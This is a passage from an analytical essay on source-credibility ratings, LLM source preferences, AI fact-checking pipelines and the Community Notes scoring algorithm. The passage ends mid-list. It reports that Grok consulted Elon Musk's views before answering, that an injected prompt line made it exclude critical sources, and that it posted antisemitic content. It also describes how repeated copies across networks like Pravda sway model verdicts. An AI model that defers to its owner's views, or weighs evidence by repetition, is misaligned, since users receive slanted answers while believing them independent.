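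Under the rules of Knowledge-Based Trust, n is 1 for a yes-or-no claim, so an outlet with an accuracy of 80% multiplies the odds by 4. If this counts as a weight of 1, a weight of 3 multiplies the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 98.5%. A lead of one vote gives the winning side odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, so the winners' accuracy is now 80% and the losers' is 20%. An accuracy of 20% means a weight of −1, so a loser's support now makes a claim less likely. In the next round the lead is five votes, and the odds are 1,024 to 1.

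| Outlets | Starting weight | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal start: A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Equal start: D, E | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| D as seed: A, B, C | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| D as seed: D | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| D as seed: E | 1 | 1 | 5 |

One person's decision about D has reversed every outlet's final weight. E ends up with the same weight as D because it agreed with D, although nobody checked E. D's weight falls from 3 to 1 after the first round, so anyone who saw only the later numbers would not know that a person had intervened.

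Real outlets make many claims, and a longer record can undo the effect of the seed. If D is the seed and each outlet makes nine more claims that everyone accepts as true, the probability that the minister resigned is 20% after the first round, 39% after the second and 85% after the third. All five outlets now have good records, so the side with three of them wins. TrustRank's seeds keep their effect because the formula gives them a new share of trust in every round. The designers therefore choose which outlets to check, how much weight a check carries, how long it lasts and which claims count as settled.

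### How far the ratings agree

Different raters mostly agree, even though their ratings depend so much on human choices. Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings that together cover 11,520 sites, including those of NewsGuard, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. After the researchers estimated the missing ratings, a single underlying score accounted for 68% of the variation.

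The raters agree more about how outlets rank than about where to set a cutoff. With a pass mark of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, 80% of the sites in a set rated by professional fact-checkers fail, compared with 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes, partly because the sets cover different sites. The same outlet can also get very different scores from different raters. Common Dreams, a progressive site, got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) and 0.03 from the fact-checkers.

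Lin and colleagues suggest that the differences in quality may therefore be real. They probably are at the extremes, since it is hard to think of a bias that would explain why Reuters scores above Infowars. But agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose each rating is the sum of an outlet's true quality, a tilt that all raters share, and the rater's own random error, and that these three are unrelated. Consider two cases:

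- Quality accounts for 80% of the variation and error for 20%, with no tilt. Any two raters correlate at 0.8, and each correlates with true quality at 0.89.
- Quality accounts for 40%, tilt for 40% and error for 20%. Any two raters still correlate at 0.8, but each correlates with true quality at only 0.63.

Someone who saw only the ratings could not tell these cases apart. Averaging six raters raises 0.89 to 0.98 but raises 0.63 only to 0.69, because it removes random errors but not a shared bias. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a bias common to all six sets would remain in their combined score.

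Different raters can also rely on the same source. In *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) argue that MBFC's ratings are one person's opinions, and that researchers use them without examining how they are produced. MBFC also counts an outlet's political position towards its credibility score. An outlet with a "high" factual rating and medium traffic gets 7 points, or "high credibility", if MBFC places it in the political centre. The same outlet would get 5 points, or "medium credibility", if MBFC placed it on the left or right. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues also claim that MBFC's data records the common sense of a ruling class. That claim is much harder to test, but the objections to the scoring don't depend on it.

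### Language models as raters

Language models may not be independent of one another as raters of news sources. Yang and Menczer tested this in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, later updated with newer models). They gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked how credible each was. The models' ratings correlated with one another at 0.79 on average, but with human experts' ratings at only 0.50. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models agree because they learned from similar text. The models also shared mistakes. Five of the nine mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's.

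Seven of the nine models overrated left-leaning outlets relative to right-leaning ones. When Yang and Menczer told the models to answer as Republicans, all nine favoured right-leaning outlets. Telling them to answer as Independents reduced the liberal tilt. Yang and Menczer measured tilt against Lin and colleagues' combined ratings, so any tilt in those ratings would come on top of the one they found. The combined ratings include MBFC's, and Yang and Menczer describe MBFC as employing a team of professional fact-checkers. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues dispute that kind of description.

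Newer work finds closer agreement between language models and experts. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, had three models rate the credibility of 47 American and German outlets. For the American outlets, the models' ratings correlated with MBFC's at 0.80 to 0.84, with Democrats' trust at 0.36 to 0.44, and with Republicans' trust at −0.24 to −0.01. Well-known outlets are probably easier to rate than thousands of obscure ones, which may explain part of the improvement.

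Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that the models lean left because they follow the experts, whose ratings are also closer to Democrats' views. The models may have memorised some of the experts' ratings. MBFC or AllSides, another ratings site, appeared in 1.8% of one model's explanations. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between another model's ratings and MBFC's, but for only eight news brands. If a model has learned MBFC's opinions, its agreement with MBFC isn't evidence that either is right.

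Asking more models does not solve this, because they tend to make the same mistakes, as the panel of nine AI judges did. A vote can even be less accurate than a single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The shared errors could be detected because legal questions have agreed answers, whereas source ratings can usually be checked only against other ratings.

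### What the critics say

Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler criticised the method of fact-checking in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013). They objected that fact-checkers pick statements without any sampling rule, treat a sentence containing several facts as a single fact, and give verdicts on causes and predictions that nobody can yet settle. For example, "The tax cut created a million jobs" combines a number that someone can look up with a causal claim that economists may argue over for years. They thought these practices assumed that political facts are never ambiguous.

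Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that the critics' examples included outlets that did not fact-check regularly, and that dedicated fact-checkers reached very consistent verdicts. Her reply is a good answer to the charge that verdicts are arbitrary, but a weaker answer to the charge about how claims are selected, because two fact-checkers can agree on every claim they both check and still check one party more than the other. Selection also affects source ratings, because failed fact-checks make up 40% of MBFC's factual score and an outlet that fact-checkers watch closely has more chances to fail.

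According to InfluenceWatch, several right-of-centre critics say NewsGuard favours traditional newspapers and is biased against conservative outlets. Breitbart published several articles attacking the company after NewsGuard rated it poorly. NewsGuard denies bias, and the wider dispute has since led to a lawsuit.

*Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization* (2025) found that NewsGuard tends to give right-leaning content lower scores, which could reflect either bias or a real difference in quality. Researchers at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna studied the ratings and found no bias against conservative outlets. They explain that small, highly partisan sites tend to lack editorial practices and transparency, and so score badly on NewsGuard's criteria. If so, the analysts are applying the criteria fairly, but critics can still say that the criteria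 favor established newsrooms, which already have staff pages and corrections desks.

NewsGuard's own records could narrow this disagreement by showing where conservative outlets lose most of their points. If they lose them on procedure, the argument is about whether procedure should count for half the score. If they lose them on false content, researchers could check those judgments by drawing factual claims at random from outlets on both sides, removing the outlets' names, and giving the claims to checkers of different politics. Random selection would also meet Uscinski and Butler's first objection. The checkers could still share a blind spot, but the outlet's name could not bias them.

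## How an AI fact-checker picks its sources and reaches a verdict

NewsGuard publishes its scores, so an outlet can dispute them. A chatbot that searches the web also favours some outlets over others, but it selects sources again for each question, and readers see a few links at most. Following one claim through such a system shows where these choices happen and who can influence them.

### One claim, step by step

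In March 2020, shortly after Bernie Sanders won the Democratic caucuses in Nevada, a viral image included the claim that he "only had 3,444 votes" there. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (Quelle and Bovet, 2023) uses this claim to illustrate an early AI fact-checker that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model received the claim, its author and its date, and could search Google before answering.

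| Step | The Sanders claim | Who can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The model searches for "Bernie Sanders Nevada 2020 votes count" | The user, through the wording of the question; the developer, through instructions |
| Retrieval | Google returns ten results, each with a title, a link and an extract | The search provider; publishers, who can tune their pages for search; the developer, who can exclude sites |
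| Ranking | The model picks the results to rely on | The developer, through training and instructions |
| Conflicts | The model compares 3,444 with the numbers in the extracts | The developer; anyone who can put the same statement on many pages |
| Verdict | The model picks one of six labels from "true" to "pants on fire", or "uncertain" | The developer, who chooses the labels |
| Citation | The model names the sites it used | The developer, who decides whether it must |

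If the results were inconclusive, the model could try another query, but it had to answer after three rounds. Quelle and Bovet gave it only the extracts because it could not handle whole web pages. Newer models can read far more, but the 12 agents tested in *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) still followed the same loop of searching, reading and deciding.

One of the extracts, from the Washington Post, listed Sanders with 6,788 and 46.8%. The 6,788 were county convention delegates Sanders won, while the votes numbered in the tens of thousands. The listing seems to refute the image even if the delegates are mistaken for votes. A model that made this mistake would still have called the claim false, and an auditor who checked only verdicts would have marked its answer correct.

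Users also have influence, because the same question can get different answers and they can choose which one to screenshot and share. DFRLab found that Grok's 312 replies about the fake Tel Aviv airport video sometimes contradicted each other within the same minute. Of the early replies, 31% accepted the damage as real. If the replies were independent, a user who asked three times would have had a 67% chance of getting at least one such reply (1 − 0.69³).

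### The election site that chatbots relied on

A publisher can influence a verdict only if the search finds its pages. At the end of October 2026, days before the US midterm elections, the Washington Post reported that chatbots were answering election questions from The Ballot Brief, an obscure one-person site. *Where Truth Lies* (Chua, 2026) discusses the case. The site's owner had no malicious intent, and the pages happened to suit language models. But the Post found several errors on the site that had also appeared in chatbot answers.

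ChatGPT's citations of the site fell sharply after the Post raised the issue. Microsoft Copilot's fell after the story ran, while Anthropic's models cited the site more. The timing suggests that OpenAI reacted to the reporters' questions. If so, a developer can drop a source within days once it wants to, but in this case OpenAI did so only after a newspaper asked. Because each company makes its own choice, one chatbot can stop citing a site while another cites it more.

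Chua thinks the models used such sites because the pages had citations and a clear structure, which served as a substitute for reliability. That is plausible, though only the companies could confirm it. AI answers also often left out official sources, which left a gap that a well-organised site about candidates could fill. States United, an American organisation that works on elections, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about voting in six states, from the fall of 2025 and the following winter. ChatGPT mentioned the state's own election website in 39.4% of its answers and Google's AI in 55.6%. Wikipedia supplied more than 12% of all cited links in 2026 and was the main source on candidates.

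Someone who wanted to deceive voters could fill the same gap on purpose. Chua's example is the Pravda network, a collection of sites that published millions of stories in a form that language models could easily absorb. Propagandists used to need an audience or a channel that people trusted, but now they can reach a chatbot's users through its answers, and those users may never learn where the information came from.

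Chua doubts that lists of approved sites can keep up with the number of new sites, and worries that such lists protect established brands. Chua instead proposes writing down the steps, perhaps 15, that a determined fact-checker takes to assess an unfamiliar site, and having an AI agent carry them out. The agent would look up the site's age, staff, links, corrections policy and past controversies, and keep a record that people could inspect.

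The record would be clearly better than a hidden choice. But most of these steps measure procedure and reputation, as half of NewsGuard's points do, and a well-funded deceptive site could hire staff and post a corrections policy. Chua expects an arms race with propagandists. People would also argue over who writes the 15 steps.

### Which outlets models pick when the content is the same

After a search returns results, the model has to choose among them. Researchers can test how much an outlet's name matters by changing only the name and keeping the text the same. For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories with identical meaning and asked which one had higher journalistic standards. The larger models consistently favoured certain outlets, and largely the same ones.

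Khan and colleagues then used real articles from AllSides, a site that collects left, centre and right coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, a model had to choose one of three articles. They changed what it knew about the outlets:

- When they showed the outlets' names, most models picked right-leaning coverage even less often than when the names were hidden.
- When they swapped the names, the choices shifted with them. Right-leaning articles did better under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.
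- When they told the models not to favour any source, little changed, and some models leaned further towards the left and centre.

The credibility scores that Yang and Menczer collected from models leaned the same way, but such scores may be a poor guide to how a model uses search results. Khan and colleagues compared the outlets that models favoured when asked directly with the ones they favoured when choosing stories, and the match varied widely. An auditor who wants to know which sources a chatbot relies on has to observe which ones it chooses in use.

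How a source is named can also affect how often a model chooses it. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the full name, but in only 53% when given the organisation's handle on X. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit this sensitivity to names by choosing ones that resemble those of trusted sources.

It is reasonable for a model to prefer some outlets, because it would make more mistakes if it gave Reuters and an anonymous blog equal weight. The preference becomes a problem when a source's name outweighs the evidence. Song and colleagues measured how often this happens in searches for products, hotels and research papers. They rotated the results so that every item appeared in every position, then compared pairs in which one item met exactly one more of the user's requirements than the other.

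Suppose a user wants a hotel with a pool and free parking. One result has both, and another has only the pool. In cases where the agent picked just one of the two, it picked the hotel without parking about 68% of the time if it favoured that hotel's booking site and avoided the other's. This fell to 19% when it had no clear preference between the sites, and to 2% when the preference was reversed.

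These results may not carry over to news. An outlet's name is probably better evidence about a news story than a booking site's name is about a hotel, so relying on it may do less harm. But Khan and colleagues found that models' preferences varied more among news outlets than among journals or shops.

The two studies also differ on whether instructions help. Khan and colleagues' general request not to be biased had almost no effect. Song and colleagues reduced the preference with a prompt aimed at the model's preconceptions about sources, and also by supplying information that was missing from the results. They also showed that when one source came with the better item more often during training, the model learned to use the source as a shortcut. A preference for big newspapers could arise in the same way, with the model relying on the newspaper's name instead of checking the story.

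Telling a model to use only certain outlets does not always work either. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with a list of ten outlets. ChatGPT and Claude cited the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN most, and seldom cited Fox News or the New York Post. But 24.9% of ChatGPT's outputs, 62.5% of Claude's and 99.4% of Gemini's fell outside the list, some because they named no source. A developer who wants firm control has to filter out other sites before they reach the model.

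### When sources contradict each other

If two retrieved pages disagree, the model has to decide which to believe. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied this with invented people, places and organisations, so that the models could not rely on memory. They showed 13 models two tables that differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, first without sources and then with a source for each. Their measure is simple:

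source preference = P(version A, with sources named) − P(version A, with no sources named)

For example, a model might give version A a probability of 50% at first, and 65% once A is attributed to a government agency and B to a social media user. Its preference for the agency is then 15 percentage points.

Across 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts, the models generally ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. That ranking is a sensible default for checking a date of birth, but a poor one when the dispute is about something the government did. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that institutions are not always more credible.

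The order turned out to be fragile. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users and varied how the users' version appeared:

| The social media version | Average change in preference (points) | Version the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy | 33.9 | Social media |
| One user, with the same copy twice | 30.0 | Social media |
| Two users, named together on one copy | 6.2 | Government |

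The number of copies of a claim influenced the models, but the number of independent sources behind it had little effect. Knowledge-Based Trust had the same weakness, which makes it easy to influence a verdict with a network of sites that repeat one another.

Developers can probably fix much of this. Schuster and colleagues retrained one small model and gave it a prompt about credibility, which cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original source preferences. They also offered all the models the option "Can't be answered", which was reasonable given how little information they had, but most seldom chose it. Llama-3.1 8B gave it a probability of only 1.5%, although Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59.4%. All 13 models were open-weight and had to answer without reasoning step by step, and today's best systems are far more capable.

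### Three cases of control by owners

Developers can intervene at any step. The best-documented examples involve Grok, partly because xAI lets users read the chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. In February 2025, users found an instruction there to ignore all sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee who had come from OpenAI added the line to Grok's prompt without asking anyone. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. He took this as a sign that the system worked. Publishing the prompt did help, because users could not have found the line in a secret one. But by the company's own account,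 a single employee had been able to exclude a category of evidence. An answer written under that rule could have cited real, accurate pages without giving readers any hint that others were missing.

In early July 2025 xAI changed Grok's instructions again. Fortune (2025) reported that the new prompt instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, which affects how the model weighs its sources. Opinion columns deserve some discount as evidence, but so do the opinions of politicians and company owners, and the instruction singled out the media. xAI also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them.

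Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). Musk said the chatbot had been "too compliant to user prompts". The Grok team later blamed a 7 July update to code that ran upstream of the chatbot and said it had removed the outdated code responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Czopek thinks both the instructions and the material Grok draws on probably contributed. Outsiders can't easily determine the cause, because a published prompt doesn't show what the surrounding code does.

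The same week, xAI released Grok 4. *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* (The Journal) describes how it sometimes looked up Musk's position before answering. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it was xAI's product, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis. If this account is right, nobody had told Grok to consult its owner. It found his views through its own searches, and deleting an instruction would not have prevented that.

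Truth Social, the platform of Trump's media company, controlled its AI search tool by limiting which sites it searched. The tool, Truth Search AI, was introduced in August 2025 and runs on technology from the AI search company Perplexity. Axios tried it and found that the answers drew on a small set of conservative outlets, most often Fox News. Perplexity said that its business customers can choose which sites their search covers, and that Truth Social had done so.

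NewsGuard AI also uses an approved list, but its list is much longer and has published criteria, so outsiders can at least dispute an exclusion. The links in both products are genuine, but readers would have to search elsewhere to find out what each list leaves out.

### Fifteen models against PolitiFact

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of how well these systems reach verdicts. DeVerna, a Stanford researcher, and colleagues gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024. Each model had to predict which of PolitiFact's six labels each claim had received, or answer that it did not have enough information.

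They scored the models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six labels. A label's F1 score is 2PR ÷ (P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the model's uses of the label that match PolitiFact's, and recall (R) is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model matched. A perfect match scores 1, and random guessing among six equally common labels would score about 0.17.

Without search, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, so some did no better than guessing. Models trained to reason at length scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, to roughly 0.77. Google's Gemini models, however, did worse with search than without it and hardly ever cited a page.

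DeVerna and colleagues then built a curated database of summaries of PolitiFact's own articles and gave each model the few summaries that best matched the claim. Scores rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. They conclude that models reason well enough and are limited mainly by whether they have the right information.

The experiment does not establish that. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the database search ranked the matching summary in the top six for 98% of the claims, so the model nearly always had the correct label in its input. The test shows that a model can recognise an old claim and copy its verdict, which is useful because false claims often come back. We learn little from it about how well a model judges evidence on a claim nobody has checked.

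The result for web search has a similar problem, because 46% of the answers from GPT-4o with search linked to the PolitiFact article that contained the answer. Quelle and Bovet had avoided this by removing fact-checking sites from the search results. Their models still did better with search than without it, so web pages other than fact-checks do help.

The GPT models cited mostly reputable sources. NewsGuard rates nearly 99% of them "Generally Credible", according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The sources also leaned left, even after DeVerna and colleagues excluded PolitiFact. They measured a site's political leaning by whether Democrats or Republicans shared its links on Twitter, which describes its audience more than its articles. They leave open whether the lean comes from the models, the search systems or the supply of reliable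 sites.

### What agreement with PolitiFact measures

In tests like this, researchers score an AI by how often it agrees with PolitiFact's labels, the human judgements that serve as reference verdicts. For example, if PolitiFact rated a set of claims true or false and was right about 85% of them, a model that agreed with it on 90% could be right about anywhere from 75% to 95% of the claims. It would be right about 95% if it disagreed only where PolitiFact was wrong, and 75% if it disagreed only where PolitiFact was right. A model that made no mistakes would score 85%, while one that copied PolitiFact would score 100%.

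Any competent fact-checker would call some claims false, such as a Facebook claim, checked by PolitiFact, that all McDonald's fries come from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's farmland. Other verdicts depend more on the checker's judgment. PolitiFact gave "Mostly False" to Mike Pence's statement that American abortion law is closer to that of China and North Korea than to that of Western European countries. To rate it, a checker has to decide what to compare, such as time limits, waiting periods or how easily women can get an abortion in practice. Reasonable people could choose differently and reach another label, so a model that predicts "Mostly False" has learned PolitiFact's choice.

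The labels in the middle of the scale depend on the same kind of judgement. "Mostly true" is for accurate statements that need clarification, and "half true" is for partly accurate ones that leave out important details, so someone has to decide which missing details are important. PolitiFact also chose which claims to check, so even a perfect score wouldn't cover the kinds of claims PolitiFact skips.

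A developer who connects a chatbot to PolitiFact's database adopts all of these standards. This may well be a good decision, since PolitiFact explains its verdicts and the chatbot might otherwise use whatever a search engine finds first.

### What better models fix

The models DeVerna and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and agents have improved a lot since. In November 2026 Mike Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, had an AI agent work through 82 new photos from X overnight. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026), he calls the results far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do.

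One photo supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them, and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox version would reach North American stores in June 2005. A reader can check both points in minutes, which makes the verdict much easier to trust than a label alone. For a photo of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress, the agent found the original, a 2023 picture from a film set, and matched the truck and the pattern on the wall behind Cena in the two images.

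Caulfield says the checks still need human validation and gives no error rate. Even if all 82 checks were correct, they would only show that the agent's error rate on photos like these is below about 3.6%. Many of the checks drew on earlier work by human fact-checkers, which Caulfield considers normal because most fact-checking repeats old fact-checks. One overnight run can't support the prediction that every fact-checker will supervise a mostly automated process by mid-2027, but the examples show abilities that the models of early 2025 did not have.

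Better models should make fewer errors in reading and searching, such as confusing delegates with votes, missing a detail in a picture or overlooking an old fact-check. They should also avoid a mistake that Grok made in June 2025, when it judged an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv to be real. DFRLab found that Grok had relied on accurate reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN about strikes on the city. Those reports were good evidence that missiles had hit Tel Aviv, but not that the video was real.

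No model can find evidence that does not exist yet. In the first hour after an explosion, there may be no original to match and no reliable report to cite, so the right answer is that nobody knows yet. Whether a chatbot says so depends partly on whether its developer trained it to. A more capable model also cannot determine which features of abortion law should count in a comparison, because the dispute is about values as well as facts.

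Some of the influences described above could even be stronger in more capable models. Khan and colleagues found stronger source preferences in larger models, and Song and colleagues found them in newer models of the Qwen and Llama families. Better instruction-following has a similar drawback. The models in *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* failed to follow instructions when they strayed from their list of ten outlets, but a model that followed instructions more reliably would also have followed Grok's February 2025 instruction more strictly.

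## How Community Notes decides what to show, and what AI writers changed

A developer can change a chatbot's answers by editing its instructions. Community Notes is harder to steer because volunteers rate each proposed note, and a published formula determines from their ratings whether X shows it. But X chose the formula, so X is the standard-setter, the party that decides which criteria an arbiter applies.

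### A formula that looks for agreement between camps

Contributors rate a note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which X's software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. X then applies a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. It predicts the rating that contributor u will give note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- μ is the baseline for all ratings.
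- i_u is the rater's generosity. Someone who calls nearly everything helpful has a high i_u.
- f_u is the rater's position on a scale that runs from one camp to the other, and f_n is the note's position on the same scale. Their product raises the prediction when rater and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.
- i_n is the helpfulness that the other terms leave unexplained. X shows the note if i_n is at least 0.40.

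The software infers the camps only from who has agreed with whom, by finding the values that best fit all the ratings. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared the inferred positions with data on which politicians people follow. In all 13 countries studied, the positions matched the main political divide, which in the United States is between left and right.

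Take two raters of ordinary generosity (i_u = 0), one at f = +1 and one at f = −1, and let μ be 0.3. If only the first likes a note, the software has to solve two equations:

0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1

0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0

The solution is i_n = 0.2 and f_n = 0.5. The formula puts much of the first rater's approval down to shared politics, and the note stays hidden. If both raters like the note, both equations equal 1, so f_n is 0, i_n is 0.7 and X shows it. The same arithmetic covers milder opinions:

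| Rating from f = +1 | Rating from f = −1 | i_n | f_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | No |

Extra support from one side doesn't raise i_n. If nine more raters at +1 like the one-sided note, their ratings give the same equation as the first rater's, so i_n stays at 0.2 even though ten of the eleven raters approve.

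These equations have no term for whether the note is true. An accurate note gets 0.2 if one camp rejects it, and a false note gets 0.7 if both camps like it. A displayed note is therefore one that both camps approved. Their agreement is some evidence that the note is true, because people have a motive to look for faults in a note that embarrasses their own side, so their approval is stronger evidence than another vote from the side that benefits. But it doesn't protect against a mistake that both camps share.

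Notes have mostly been accurate where researchers have checked them against settled knowledge, whether or not the notes were displayed. Allen and colleagues examined notes about Covid-19 vaccines and found 97% entirely accurate. This is encouraging, but vaccine safety has an unusually large scientific literature to check against.

The opposite problem arose in June 2026, during the count in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. A screenshot seemed to show that Spencer Pratt, the main conservative candidate, had received none of 24,000 new votes. In fact, the Associated Press's automated feed had updated one group of candidates a minute before the group that included Pratt. He gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either main rival. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts that made the false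 claim and had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes correctly rebutted the claim, but X showed none of the 60. Disagreement among raters, not a shortage of ratings, blocked nearly all of them.

The rule also kept eight notes defending the false claim from being shown. But the county's records were public, and a federal prosecutor appointed under Trump had called the claim false, so it is hard to see what more evidence a note could have offered. DiResta concludes that the system may establish only whether people who disagree about a claim can agree on a note.

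### Why most notes never appear

The live system is stricter than the example with two raters. It includes a penalty that pulls every note's score towards zero until enough ratings come in. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, works out that this has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings that contribute nothing to the note's helpfulness. For a note with k ratings:

i_n = r × k ÷ (k + 8.97)

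Here r is the average of the ratings after the formula subtracts μ, generosity and politics from each. The note that both camps liked has r = 0.7. With two ratings, its score is now only 0.13, and it needs 12 such ratings to reach 0.40.

A Helpful rating can therefore take a note off the site. Suppose the note has exactly 12 ratings and a score just over 0.40, and then a very generous rater (i_u = 0.4) also marks it Helpful. That rating leaves only 1 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.3, which lowers the average. If nothing else changes, the score falls to 0.396 and the note is no longer shown.

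X also requires f_n to be between −0.5 and 0.5 and applies several other checks. It recalculates the scores every hour and locks a note's status two weeks after the note is created. Since late 2025, a second model has let X approve some notes with fewer ratings.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X showed 12% of the notes written up to March 2025 that called a post misleading. Raters rejected 3%, and the other 85% never got a verdict. Around the 2024 US presidential election, X showed 6.9% of election notes, compared with 14.7% of all notes in the same period. X also showed a smaller share of election notes around British, French and German elections, though the gap was smaller. It showed 39% of notes about scams and impersonation.

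Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call this under-moderation by design. The percentages alone don't prove that, because some election notes are probably opinions that deserved to fail, and nobody counted how many. The Los Angeles case is narrower but better evidence, because its accurate notes can be counted.

The notes that do appear tend to be late. In early 2025, the median note appeared 15 hours and 17 minutes after the post. Reposting on X has a half-life of about six hours, so if that half-life holds, about 83% of a post's reposts have already happened by then. About ten of those hours typically passed before anyone submitted the successful note, so slow rating explains only part of the delay.

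Laprevotte argues that X could safely show more notes. Among undecided notes that met all the other main requirements, about a third (178,783) had good enough ratings but too few of them, and many were no longer getting new ones. Under Laprevotte's alternative, X would show a note once its support was at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of several notes X had shown before. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published 35,945 that X had not, but missed about a quarter of those X did publish. In X's public data, a sampled group of raters graded the added notes about as highly as the notes that only X's rule had shown. This suggests that requiring a minimum number of ratings keeps many notes from being shown and improves quality little.

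Requiring support from both camps protects against small groups who coordinate their votes in favour of a note, but a determined part of one camp can be enough to hide a note by voting against it. *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors*, in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), describes a note on a post claiming that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. Raters approved the note within about three hours. The poster then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it unhelpful, and about a day later it lost its approved status. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign was the cause.

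### What changed when X dropped majority rule

Until 28 February 2022, a note in the pilot succeeded if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. The one-sided note with ten approvals out of eleven would have passed. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes from the months before and after the switch to see whether the new rule changed how people behaved.

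Contributors split less cleanly into two opposing groups, with the score on a measure of this division falling from 0.740 to 0.649. But they also became more hostile, with negative relationships rising from 32% to 39% of the total. Bertani and colleagues suggest that contributors had to build up a rating record before they could write notes, and that voting a note down takes less work than checking its sources. The number of raters roughly doubled in the same period, which could have made the original groups less distinct, but the main pattern also held among people who took part both before and after.

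The quality of notes did not change significantly. The average i_n stayed about the same (p = 0.645). Bertani and colleagues also had ten outside evaluators judge each of 160 notes, half from each period. The later notes scored 28.8 on average and the earlier ones 15.5, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). In their discussion, Bertani and colleagues nevertheless associate the switch with higher helpfulness, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

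The null result is also weak evidence about whether the new rule chose better notes, which was its purpose. The 160 notes were drawn at random from everything contributors wrote, whether or not it was ever approved, so the test mainly measures whether people wrote better notes. Comparing the average i_n has a similar weakness, because the researchers fitted the model separately to each period and the baseline μ could have absorbed a general improvement. A sample of approved notes from each period would be a more direct test.

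### How an AI earns the right to write notes

The first AI note writer joined Community Notes on 2 September 2025. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the interface that AI writers use. The researchers all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company that also makes Grok, so they are describing their own system.

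A new AI writer has to pass three tests on its 50 most recent trial notes:

- At least 95% must have links that work.
- A classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse.
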